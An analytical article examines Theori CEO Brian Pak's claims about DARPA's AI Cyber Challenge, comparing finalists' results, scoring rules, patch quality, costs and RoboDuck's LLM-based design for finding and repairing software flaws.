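# Brian Pak on what DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed about autonomous vulnerability repair

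## Brian Pak, the contest and what he says it showed

Brian Pak (박세준, also written Park Se-joon) is the co-founder and chief executive of Theori, a security company that breaks into clients' systems, with their permission, to find flaws they can fix before attackers exploit them. In August 2025 Theori's program RoboDuck took third place in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants had to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other people's code without human help. Pak said afterwards that the result proved the approach was already useful.

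DARPA aimed the contest at open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and public utilities run on a great deal of it, and much of it depends on volunteers. The maintainers, who look after each project and decide which changes go in, face more flaws than they can handle. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final, the programme manager Andrew Carney says the shortage is more in repair than in discovery, since plenty of effort already goes into finding flaws automatically and much less into producing fixes.

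### A career in competitive hacking

Pak earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University in 2011 and a master's in 2012, according to Dreamhack's *Meet the Brian Pak*, an undated interview on a training site that Theori runs. He discovered capture-the-flag contests in his first year at the university. In these contests, teams race to break into programs the organisers have prepared and find a hidden string of text, the flag, which proves they got in.

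In 2009 Pak and a fellow student, Andrew Wesie, founded the university's hacking team, PPP (the Plaid Parliament of Pwning). PPP won its first title in 2013 at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacking conference that hosts the best-known of these contests. It now has nine titles, a record, according to Xint, the website of Theori's product line. A coalition of PPP, a team called Maple Bacon and Theori's own team, The Duck, won the last four, from 2022 to 2025. RoboDuck takes its name from The Duck. Theori sometimes counts all nine titles as its own, which slightly overstates its record, since the first came three years before the company existed. Pak and Wesie founded Theori in 2016, the year Samsung bought part of their earlier company, Kaprica Security.

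Pak's claim about AIxCC rests partly on this history, because he credits the result to attackers' know-how as well as to AI. His own part in RoboDuck is less clear. He told Dreamhack that he now spends more time managing the company than hacking, and no public record places him among the people who wrote the system. It makes more sense to see him as the head of the company that built it.

### What the machines had to do

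The contest called each entry a cyber reasoning system, meaning a program that finds, proves and patches software flaws by itself. Seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study built on the organisers' database, that the scored round lasted about 143 hours and included 48 scored challenges. Each challenge was a real open-source project written in C or Java, with between about 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code.

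In 16 of the challenges, the system had to search a project's entire code, as a developer might before a new release. In the other 32, it had to find what a single change to the code had broken. The time limit was 12 hours for a full search and 6 for a single change, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

The organisers planted most of the flaws by writing them into copies of the real software. Carney said they did this so that no person or language model could have seen the flaws before. In the full searches, a system could also score for a zero-day, a real flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.

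To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, proving it is real. The traditional way to find such an input is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it crash. The main alternative is static analysis, which looks for flaws by examining the code without running it. Static analysis can cover a lot of code quickly, but it tends to produce false positives, reports of flaws that don't exist. During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 static-analysis reports, five of them wrong, and each system had to judge which were correct.

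The last job was to write a patch, a change to the source code that removes the flaw without breaking the program. Patches had to pass automatic tests, and people also assessed them after the contest.

Nobody could intervene in a system once the round had started. Each system ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, cut off from the general internet but with access to commercial large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Several teams built LLM agents, in which a model works in steps, calling tools and acting on the results. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLM use. Spending less brought no reward, as Theori (2025) noted in a post on RoboDuck's design, so teams had no reason to economise except to make the money last.

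The systems in the final did run with "no human intervention", but people had already done some of the tedious work. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, so people had already packaged them to build automatically and written the harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs into a chosen part of the code. The organisers also issued five challenges without harnesses, but did not score them. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and handling unfamiliar build systems among the things a future contest should test.

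### How the points worked

Theori's post gives the basic values. Every score decayed from 100% to 50% as the deadline approached:

| Submission | Points if sent at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement of a static-analysis report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |

A system that sent a valid proof and a working patch the moment a challenge opened would therefore earn 2 + 6 = 8 points, compared with 1 + 3 = 4 points at the deadline. The weights reflect how much developer time each submission should save, so a patch counted three times as much as a proof.

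Systems could earn more than eight points for a flaw by also submitting a bundle, which identified a particular proof, patch or report judgement as concerning the same flaw. A complete and correct bundle earned up to 7 more points, and a wrong one could lose as many. The idea was that maintainers have less sorting to do when everything about a flaw arrives together, but a wrongly labelled bundle wastes more of their time than no bundle.

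The sum for each challenge then went through an accuracy multiplier, which fell when a system sent in faulty or duplicate patches. Written out, with the team's final score as the total over all challenges:

Challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report judgements + bundles)

The multiplier reduced scores less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues report that a system lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of the challenge's points at 50% and 13% at 40%. Those figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct. In the example above, a system that was right half the time would keep about 7.5 of its 8 points.

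This left room for gambling. Suppose the same system, with its proof and patch both accepted, adds a speculative patch for a second flaw. If the patch fails, the system's accuracy drops to two thirds and it loses about 0.1 points. If the patch works, the system gains between 3 and 6 points. A maintainer would judge the trade differently, because someone has to spend time reading and rejecting every bad patch. The penalty began to hurt only when wrong submissions piled up, as it did for Theori.

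### First in 2024, third in 2025

Theori recounts in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that it passed over the track that offered DARPA funding, entered the open track late, in the spring of 2024, and assigned only two employees to the work. The semifinal that August was much smaller than the final, with four hours per challenge, three modest computers and $100 of LLM credit. Only flaws introduced by recent changes counted, and a system could not submit a patch unless it had first triggered the flaw. The organisers dropped that requirement for the final because it held back systems that were better at fixing flaws than at finding them.

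Theori says RoboDuck came first in the semifinal, with the most achievements and the most distinct classes of flaw. Each of the seven finalists received $2 million to develop its system for another year, as Trail of Bits (2025), the eventual runner-up, explained. Theori's later publicity mentions the $2 million alongside RoboDuck's first place, which wrongly suggests that the money was for winning.

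Sources also disagree about how many teams competed. Trail of Bits gives 42, as do Zhang and colleagues, who include the organisers, and this is the better-supported figure for the semifinal. Theori's August 2025 press release says "over 100 teams" without explaining the figure. It may include teams that registered but never submitted a system, though that is a guess.

DARPA announced the final result at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, came first with 392.8 points and won $4 million. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4 points and won $3 million. Theori came third with 210.7 points and won $1.5 million. The fourth team scored 153.7.

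The gap of 8.7 points between second and third came from the accuracy multiplier. It took 16.3 points off RoboDuck's score, the largest deduction in the final, and 0.6 off Trail of Bits' score. Without it, Theori would have finished second. Reliability also affected the ranking considerably. RoboDuck's score flattened after the fourth of the round's seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the spread between teams to whether their systems kept running. Third place is therefore a poor measure of how good RoboDuck was at any one task, and may overstate or understate it.

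### Pak's claim

In a press release three days after the announcement (Theori, 2025), Pak called the result a pivotal moment for the security of the software the world depends on. He said RoboDuck had found zero-days automatically, and that this proved that combining deep offensive expertise with advanced AI "is already delivering critical security results today". He added that the combination was dealing with complex flaws that were "previously impossible to solve at scale".

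This is a good argument. A system might do well on planted flaws by learning what planted flaws look like. The zero-days were already in software that people use, and maintainers and other researchers had missed them. An autonomous program found them within a fixed time and budget. If that happened even a few times, then autonomous discovery works on real code. On this reading, third place hardly matters, and the remaining questions are how often, how cheaply and how reliably it works.

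Pak's claim is narrow because his evidence is about *finding* flaws. He says nothing specific about patches, which earned the finalists more points than any other kind of submission and which Carney thought the field lacked. The "expertise" half of the claim is also hard to test from the results, because the contest ranked whole systems, all with access to much the same commercial models. No one has run an experiment to separate what Theori's hackers contributed from what the models did. Theori also benefits commercially if the contest proves that its approach works, because it sells Xint Code, a source-code analyser that grew out of its AIxCC work. Pak may still be right, but his case needs to be judged on the organisers' data and on other teams' accounts wherever those exist.

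Those two sentences in the press release seem to be all Pak has said publicly about AIxCC, in English or Korean. Some of his other remarks on AI and hacking are more cautious. In the Dreamhack interview, he says simply telling an AI to do something rarely gives the expected result on complex, real-world problems. Someone has to supply context, check the output and redirect the AI when needed, a role he calls "still very much a human responsibility". He also thinks forecasting five or ten years ahead is risky, and that even next month is hard to predict.

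This is in tension with the press release but doesn't flatly contradict it. A person using an AI has to judge whether its answer is good, whereas RoboDuck could run a proof and check whether the program crashed. The tension is greater for patches, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

Pak returned to the subject of checking in 2026, when Theori joined a South Korean government project to build an AI model for cybersecurity. The ZDNet Korea journalist 김 (2026), in *티오리, 'AI 보안 특파모' 개발 참여…'진트' 노하우 녹여낸다*, quotes him as saying that a model needs not only security knowledge but also the ability to find flaws in a real environment and verify them. In December 김's colleague 박 (2026), in *박세준 티오리 대표 "AI 공격 비용 하락, 이젠 모두가 표적"*, covered a talk in Seoul where Pak said that AI had made attacks so cheap that every organisation was now a target. He also said that during long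 hacking tasks, models forget what they have done and repeat failed attempts. His remedy was to build a better memory into the software around the model.

People at Theori other than Pak do nearly all the talking about the contest itself. The company's technical posts carry the account name Xint instead of an author's name. Tyler Nighswander and a colleague named only as Tim discussed RoboDuck for an hour and a half in CTF Radiooo's *01B* (2025), a podcast episode from July, before anyone knew the results. The show notes list the system's possible brittleness and the team's strategy for submitting patches among the topics.

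Nighswander, who was on the team that won DARPA's 2016 contest for automated hacking systems, also spoke for Theori on DARPA's podcast and gave a fuller version of Pak's argument. He said Theori's team had been fairly confident of solving planted flaws. But they were surprised that test runs on the contest's practice material kept turning up real security flaws that the projects' own developers didn't know about.

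## How well the systems found and fixed flaws, compared with 2016

The seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's official announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave lower percentages, 77% and 61%, because the organisers then thought they had planted 70 flaws. These totals include every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found or patched, and no single system did nearly this well.

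The systems also found real flaws, which matter most to Pak's argument. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues, who had longer to sort the data, count 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12. The systems therefore patched about three fifths of the real flaws they found by DARPA's count, or about half by the later one, compared with four fifths of the planted flaws. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java projects, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C projects.

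Theori's press release describes zero-days as critical flaws, but the published descriptions don't justify so strong a claim. Most of the Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can knock a service offline but rarely gives an attacker control of it. Two of the ten C flaws are buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory. These can be far more serious, but the list gives no severity ratings, so it doesn't show whether any of the flaws were critical.

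DARPA also says the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The 24 projects in the scored challenges contain a little under ten million lines in total, so DARPA's figure must count much of the same code repeatedly. The largest project, the network analyser Wireshark, supplied seven of the 48 challenges.

### What ordinary fuzzing would have found

Pak said the technology was solving complex flaws that nobody could previously solve at scale. The best test of this is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the finalists with parallel fuzzing, in which many fuzzers run at once and share the inputs they discover. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that parallel fuzzing could not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fuzzing alone could have found the other 32. The organisers had made some of those easy on purpose, to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

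Fifteen of the 22 came from challenges where the system had to examine a single change to the code. A language model could read the change, which told it roughly where to look, and work out an input that would trigger the flaw. Models also helped where an input had to follow a strict format or pass a check that random data almost never passes. Every system failed on flaws that involved encryption, because the models kept getting the calculations wrong.

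There is less support for Pak's point about deep offensive expertise. The fourth-placed team, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, came from universities, and an AI model wrote over 90% of its system's code. That system, FuzzingBrain, proved as many flaws as the one from Trail of Bits, a professional security company. This suggests that much of the improvement over fuzzing came from the commercial models, which every team could use. FuzzingBrain's designers were still specialists, though, so expertise may still have been necessary.

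Some failures had mundane causes. Several systems missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, because a project was too large for their disks or had an unusual build. One flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested an input once discarded a valid proof.

### RoboDuck's 34 flaws

Theori says RoboDuck found 34 vulnerabilities "in real-world software", including zero-days. Data from Zhang and colleagues supports that count. They report that 61.8% of RoboDuck's proofs counted as accurate, which works out to 34 of 55. Only one proof per flaw could count, so these are 34 different flaws.

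The wording overstates the result, because the 34 include flaws the organisers had planted in copies of the software. Nobody seems to have published how many were planted. DARPA counted only 18 real flaws, so at least 16 of RoboDuck's 34 were planted, and probably many more. FuzzingBrain's *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports that six of the 28 flaws that system found were zero-days. Carney gave Theori an award for finding the most real flaws in Java, while Team Atlanta found the most overall.

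The same accuracy figures give the number of patches for each of the top four teams:

| Team | Flaws proved | Patches submitted | Patches accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (1st) | 43 | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits (2nd) | 28 | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori (3rd) | 34 | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain (4th) | 28 | 60 | 14 | 23% |

Trail of Bits and FuzzingBrain's makers published the same totals for their own systems. RoboDuck therefore proved six more flaws than the second-placed system and had one more patch accepted. But it came third at best in finding flaws. Carney's scoreboard gives the sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, 70 points for its proofs. Each proof earned at most two points, so the team proved at least 36 flaws.

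Some of the two thirds of RoboDuck's patches that were rejected may have worked, because duplicate patches counted as inaccurate even if they fixed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the rejected patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. They think this was probably because RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

The other teams' results fit that explanation. Four systems worked out the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs, and on Carney's scoreboard between 89% and 95% of their submissions were correct. For the three that didn't, from Theori, Fuzzing Brain and the last-placed team Lacrosse, the figure was between 43% and 54%. However, those three were also the only ones to submit patches for flaws they hadn't triggered, so either practice, or both, could explain their lower accuracy.

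Under the scoring rules, a duplicate proof could lose points to the time decay but didn't lower a system's accuracy, so every team sent each new proof as soon as it had one. Patches without proofs were riskier, so RoboDuck held them for at least 45 minutes and sent them only if its proven patches had been succeeding. By contrast, the system from Shellphish, the fifth-placed team, waited at least an hour before submitting any patch and fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes first. All its patches counted as accurate, but they earned 54 points, while RoboDuck's earned 110 before the accuracy deduction.

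### How the organisers judged a patch

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers applied each patch to the original code, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests, which check that the software still does its job. These included the project's own public tests and sometimes extra ones the organisers had written. After the deadline, they ran every proof that they or any team had produced for the flaw, and the patch had to stop every crash. A team's proof could therefore make a rival's patch fail. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out this element of game theory before the result.

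People then reviewed the patches. The rules forbade repairs that merely hid a problem. For example, if a program released the same memory twice, a system was not allowed to fix it by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

Pooling everyone's proofs is a good idea because a patch that blocks one input may let another through, but it works best when there are many proofs. For a planted flaw, the organisers had their own proofs and those of up to seven teams. If only one system found a real flaw, its patch might be tested against only one input, written by that same system. So the automatic test was probably weakest for zero-days, where Pak's claim depends on it most.

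Functional tests can also miss faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues had two patching agents attempt the planted flaws under laboratory conditions, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts found that 26 of one agent's 57 passing patches (46%) were wrong, as were 20 of the other's 53 (38%).

Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by adding an arbitrary limit to a loop that should have ended by itself. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test checked. A few introduced new flaws.

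These error rates are for the laboratory agents; the finalists' systems mostly did better. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that wrong patches "remain prevalent overall". Their group includes members of Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA run the contest, so they had little reason to be harsh.

DARPA's total of 43 repaired flaws still looks sound. Together, the laboratory agents correctly repaired 36 planted flaws. The finalists repaired 27 of those and 16 others, which matches DARPA's total, and at least two security experts checked the patch results behind that count. The laboratory agents also fixed nine flaws that the finalists did not, which suggests that the finalists could have patched more. Sometimes a system never found the flaw, or ran out of time while a large project was still building.

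Nobody repaired the other 11 planted flaws. Seven of them were in Java, and most of those were infinite loops, which leave little trace of where the fault lies. In one Java library for office documents, several teams triggered flaws but none produced a working patch.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA ran a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), from 2014 to 2016. The targets were compiled programs written for the contest, so the systems worked from machine instructions without source code. The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system made for the CGC. Kim and colleagues describe the contest as a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture.

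Each system had to find flaws in the programs, attack its rivals' copies and protect its own. The main techniques were fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the code. ForAllSecure, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon, built the winning system, Mayhem. Theori says its AIxCC team included members of the team that won with Mayhem.

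| | CGC, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Compiled programs made for the contest | Source code of real C and Java projects, most with planted flaws |
| Main methods | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | Fuzzing and language models |
| Proof of a flaw | A working attack | An input that causes a crash |
| Repair | An altered compiled program | A change to the source code |
| Contact between systems | Direct attack and defence | Proofs tested rivals' patches |
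| Result | Mayhem beat the other systems | The field found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 |

AIxCC was much closer to a maintainer's work than the 2016 contest was. Its targets were programs that people use, which are large and awkward to build. The repairs also had to be more useful. In 2016 a system could protect a program by adding general defences without working out what was wrong. A maintainer has to read a source-code patch and maintain it for years, so the patch needs to address the particular flaw.

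The earlier contest was more demanding in other ways. Its systems had to produce attacks that did something useful to an attacker. AIxCC accepted a crash, and many crashes are useless to an attacker. The CGC systems also had no access to source code, which language models read well.

The scores from the two contests aren't comparable. A CGC score measured how a system did against particular opponents, while AIxCC awarded points for speed, patches and correct grouping. Nobody has published a run of Mayhem on the 2025 challenges or of RoboDuck on the 2016 programs. The closest measure of progress is the 22 flaws that parallel fuzzing couldn't find, but it is an imperfect comparison with 2016 because Mayhem used symbolic execution as well as fuzzing.

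Pak doesn't seem to have publicly compared the two contests. Theori calls AIxCC the "spiritual successor" to the CGC. It also says its engineers knew the older techniques well but built RoboDuck around language models, partly because the system would improve as the models did.

### Which parts of Pak's claim hold up

Pak's case is strongest on finding and proving flaws. If the organisers run a model's input and the program crashes, the model did not imagine the flaw. RoboDuck proved 34 flaws this way, and the award for real Java flaws confirms that some of them were zero-days. It is more doubtful whether they were "critical security results".

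The evidence that the systems can repair flaws is weaker, though still good. RoboDuck had 20 patches accepted, a substantial result for a program working alone, and only Team Atlanta had more. But RoboDuck submitted 63 patches in all, and the laboratory results show why someone should still read a patch that has passed every test. Seven of the eight wrong bundles submitted across the whole field failed because their patches didn't work, which also suggests that repair is the systems' weakest area.

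Team Atlanta's winning system kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, which showed that an autonomous system could handle dozens of large projects over nearly six days. Theori's system, RoboDuck, did not keep scoring throughout. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a Wireshark challenge in the third phase overwhelmed it, because the compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. RoboDuck was also still reporting work on first-phase challenges then, which may have made matters worse. Theori could presumably fix these engineering faults, but in August 2025 Pak's claim about scale fitted Team Atlanta's system better than his own company's.

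## How RoboDuck worked, and the limits of false positives and cost

RoboDuck collected suspected flaws from several sources, discarded most of them, and tried to prove and patch the rest. Theori described this design when it released the code in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who had at least two experts read each finalist's code, describe the same basic system.

### Collecting suspects

One source of bug reports was Infer, a static analyser from Meta that tracks values across functions and generally reports any operation it can't prove safe. Theori chose it because it handles several languages and needs no project-specific rules. Many of the operations it reports are in fact safe, and Theori puts its false-positive rate at around 99.9%, or about one real flaw per thousand reports. Infer also missed real flaws, partly because of bugs in its own overflow checks, some of which Theori fixed.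 Infer has to observe the build, which was simple enough for C, but Theori didn't use Infer for Java.

Two language models also read the code directly. Each looked at single functions with little context and, separately, at several related files together, which gave it a chance of spotting flaws that span functions. The projects were too large for agents to explore at this stage, so the models had to answer in one pass without tools. They found several flaws that traditional techniques missed, but also raised many false alarms.

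Challenges based on a single code change were much easier. Two agents examined the change, one of them using a version with apparently irrelevant code removed. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains that the agent had to list the conditions that would trigger each suspected flaw, mainly to make it consider whether anything could. Theori reports far fewer false positives on these challenges. They made up two thirds of the scored challenges, so false positives were mostly a problem in the other third.

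RoboDuck also ran fuzzers to support its agents. The fuzzers used the harnesses that came with each project and sample inputs that Theori had downloaded before the contest. When they stopped reaching new code, an agent looked for large areas they had never reached and wrote inputs to reach them. RoboDuck also gave the fuzzers any inputs its agents wrote while trying to prove a vulnerability. Sometimes the fuzzers used these to crash the program before the agents did.

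### The filter

RoboDuck couldn't afford to study each of the tens of thousands of possible reports properly, so it started with a cheap test. A language model labelled each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and RoboDuck used the probability the model gave to each label instead of the label itself. Because the same model can answer the same question differently, RoboDuck took several samples to produce a score between 0 and 1. The test cost about $0.001 per report.

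An agent then studied the highest-scoring reports, using tools to browse the source code. It decided whether each flaw was real and added details for the later stages, at about $0.50 per report. RoboDuck sent at most the top 20% of reports to this agent, or fewer if it reached the task's spending cap. For *N* reports, the maximum cost was therefore:

Filtering cost = $0.001 × *N* + $0.50 × 0.2 × *N*

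Suppose a project produces 20,000 reports. Scoring them all costs $20, and studying the top 4,000 costs $2,000. Studying all 20,000 would cost $10,000.

The saving depends on how well the cheap score ranks real flaws. If one report in a thousand is real, the pile contains 20 real flaws, and a random ranking would put only four of them in the top fifth. If the model puts 16 there instead, each real flaw that reaches the agent costs about $126. Recovering the other four would mean studying 16,000 more reports for $8,000, or $2,000 per flaw. Stopping at 20% looks sensible on those numbers, unless an attacker uses one of the four missed flaws.

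If a report of a real flaw falls below the cut, RoboDuck won't try to prove or patch the flaw from that report. It may still find the flaw another way, for instance if a fuzzer hits it or a different report describes it better. Theori's account gives no figure for how many real flaws the cut discarded, which readers would need to judge whether 20% was the right cutoff.

The spending cap may have mattered more than the 20% rule. Theori had $50,000 for language models, an average of about $1,040 for each of the 48 scored challenges. Filtering alone would cost nearly twice that average for the project in the example.

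The organisers sent out 13 static-analysis reports, eight of them valid, which provide a small independent test of how well models judge such reports. Shellphish's system, which relied on a model's judgement, got nine right, and 42-b3yond-6ug's, which used a model with a fallback, got ten. Calling every report valid would have scored eight, so both did only slightly better than that, though 13 reports are too few for a firm conclusion. RoboDuck's cheap score had an easier job because it only had to rank the reports, and later stages could catch false alarms that got through.

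### Proving and patching

Suspects that survived went to a main agent, which tried to write an input that triggered the flaw. So that it could concentrate on the flaw, another agent wrote an encoder, a short Python program that turns meaningful values, such as a username and password, into the exact format a harness requires. RoboDuck tested the encoder separately and reused it for other suspects in the same harness. The main agent couldn't read the source code or operate a debugger itself, so it sent questions to agents that could.

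Theori compares an agent's task to a maze in which every step risks a wrong turn, so it considers several small tasks safer than one large one. It limited the agents' tools for the same reason. An agent with unrestricted commands might search the Linux source code for "main" and get back nine megabytes of text, far more than it could handle. RoboDuck's search tool instead returned an error with an instruction to narrow the query. If the proof-writing agent kept failing, RoboDuck prompted it to propose three explanations and test each with the debugger.

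Theori was wrong to claim that no other team had language models write proofs directly. Zhang and colleagues count five teams with agents for this purpose. Based on an interview with the Fuzzing Brain team, Trail of Bits estimated that the team's system produced about 90% of its proofs that way.

RoboDuck ran three models on each proof at once: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3. It stopped the other two when one succeeded. This cost more but saved time, and the contest rewarded speed and did not score spending. For the same reason, the patching agent started work at the same time as the proof-writing agent, before anyone knew whether the flaw was real. A maintainer would probably want to do both more slowly to save money.

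The patching agent worked much like an ordinary coding assistant. Whenever an agent or a fuzzer found an input that triggered the flaw, RoboDuck ran the patched program on it. If the program still crashed, RoboDuck restarted the patching process and added that input to the tests the next patch had to pass. This is a good design because the tests get harder as the system finds more inputs that crash patched programs.

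RoboDuck could also submit patches for suspected vulnerabilities it had failed to prove. Trail of Bits describes a limit of two such speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. This made sense as a way to win points because the contest penalised wrong submissions so lightly, but it let false positives past the system's strongest check.

### What $152 per task leaves out

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task across all seven teams. It compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison favors the AI systems because a bounty pays for a valid report, whereas the $152 is the average cost of an attempt. Since not every attempt could produce a patch, and eight of the scored challenges contained no planted flaw, the cost per accepted patch must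 have been higher.

DARPA doesn't define "task" in its announcement. If it means one of the 53 challenges, including the five unscored ones, the average team spent about $8,000 of its $135,000 budget. That seems low for large systems running for nearly six days, so a task may be something smaller than a challenge.

The average also leaves out the cost of development. Each finalist had received $2 million, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team another $50,000 in model credits to build its system. The $2 million alone comes to nearly $38,000 per challenge. That figure overstates running costs, because a finished system can examine other projects, though someone has to maintain it. The $152 also excludes the work of preparing projects for the contest and the time maintainers need to check the system's output.

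Theori looks efficient among the finalists. Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck, Trail of Bits' system and Team Atlanta's led in points per dollar. RoboDuck also spent less on language models than Trail of Bits' system did, even though Trail of Bits designed its system to use models more sparingly. RoboDuck's loss of momentum after the fourth phase may explain some of the lower spending, because a stalled system may also stop spending.

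### Failures in the supporting code

Theori says the main failures it had to fix came from what it calls scaffolding, the ordinary software around the models, rather than from the basic approach. RoboDuck needed a lot of this software. A single Python process managed thousands of jobs at once. Each project needed several builds, including ones for debugging, measuring which code had run, and testing each patch. RoboDuck ran builds and fuzzing on a fixed set of other machines, so it had to transfer files back and forth over the network.

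Theori chose a fixed set of machines because it was more predictable than adding machines on demand, and no engineer could step in during the contest. That is reasonable, but a fixed set may cope badly with an unexpectedly large project, such as the Wireshark challenge that probably stalled RoboDuck. After the 2024 semifinal, Theori had already called robustness perhaps the most important area, and said its program tried to return the most useful result it could when something went wrong, instead of stopping with an error.

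### Should language models come first?

The finalists disagreed about how much to trust language models. Theori wanted its agents to copy how human researchers work, with fuzzing and static analysis as backup. It thought this would work better than fuzzing alone, and expected RoboDuck to improve "for free" as the models did. It also admits it found this approach the most exciting.

Theori describes its 2024 semifinal system as using language models to strengthen traditional tools, which seems to contradict its claim that it put models first "from the outset". It chose that design partly because of cost. Reading the whole Linux kernel with the cheapest available model would have cost about $130, over the $100 limit. The final's larger budget made a different design affordable.

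Trail of Bits used established tools wherever they worked and models where those tools fell short. Its engineers broke each job into small, fixed steps, which they believed mid-priced models could handle. Team Atlanta ran many methods side by side. It reasoned that any technique that finds something the others miss is worth keeping, and that independent methods make the whole system more robust. For example, a fuzzer still works if a model invents a flaw or gives a different answer each time.

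The final ranking doesn't settle this, because a low score could reflect a weak method, a crash or a bad submission strategy. Team Atlanta won with a combined system, while 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing and used models in support, came sixth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent could have reached the top three if they had run reliably.

The points for proofs, split by programming language, are more informative:

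| Team | Main approach to finding flaws | C | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many methods combined | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing, with models filling gaps | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Theori | Models first | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Models first | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | Many methods combined | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing first | 49.1 | 21.1 |

Of these six teams, the two that put models first had the best Java scores and the worst C scores. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' laboratory runs, in which fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted C flaws but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs tend to follow stricter rules. RoboDuck did best in Java, where it did not use Infer.

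Outages distort these numbers too. Team Atlanta's system failed silently on a Java project with seven planted flaws, and many of the C flaws that suited fuzzing came in the later phases, when RoboDuck was having problems. But Fuzzing Brain shows the same pattern, and it had no reported breakdown of that kind. Most likely, models and fuzzers are good at different things, which favours combining them. Proving this would require moving the teams' techniques onto one platform and testing them with equal resources, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive for their study.

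### Did better models bring free gains?

By 2026 Theori's successor product, Xint Code, could use much stronger models, and the company's position had shifted a little. Leano (2026), in *The Frontier Isn’t the Model*, writes that Xint tests each new model on every part of its pipeline, because no single model has ever been best at everything. He says new capabilities generally lead to "more scaffolding, not less", so the gains from better models still require engineering work. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, expect stronger models to let designers simplify their systems.

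Xint's evidence is a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Becker and Martin (2026), in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, report that Xint Code, using publicly available models, found the flaws Anthropic had highlighted in four projects, though they call one match only probable. It also found 12 other flaws. However, they pointed it at the parts of each project that contained the known flaws. In the operating system OpenBSD, that meant about 29,000 lines of networking code. This was a fair test of analysis, but the task was much easier than searching a whole project.

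Another security company, Vidoc Security, got more mixed results from two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model reproduced the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD in all three runs. In the same workflow, Claude reproduced the OpenBSD flaw every time and GPT never did, so the choice of model mattered. Neither fully reproduced the flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Xint Code found that flaw using both models together, which lends some support to Xint's view that the surrounding system also matters.

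Using a broader measure, the research organisation Epoch AI found that records of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect better models, but also more people using them to search for flaws.

### False positives in 2026

*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) puts the rate at under 25%. This isn't comparable with Infer's 99.9%, which covers raw reports at the start of RoboDuck's pipeline, because Xint's rate covers only the most severe findings at the end of a scan. Researchers try to reproduce each of these findings, which usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, and count it as false if they fail.

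| Project scanned | Severe findings tested | Not reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Ghostscript (document processing) | 21 | 4 | 19% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 27 | 6 | 22% |
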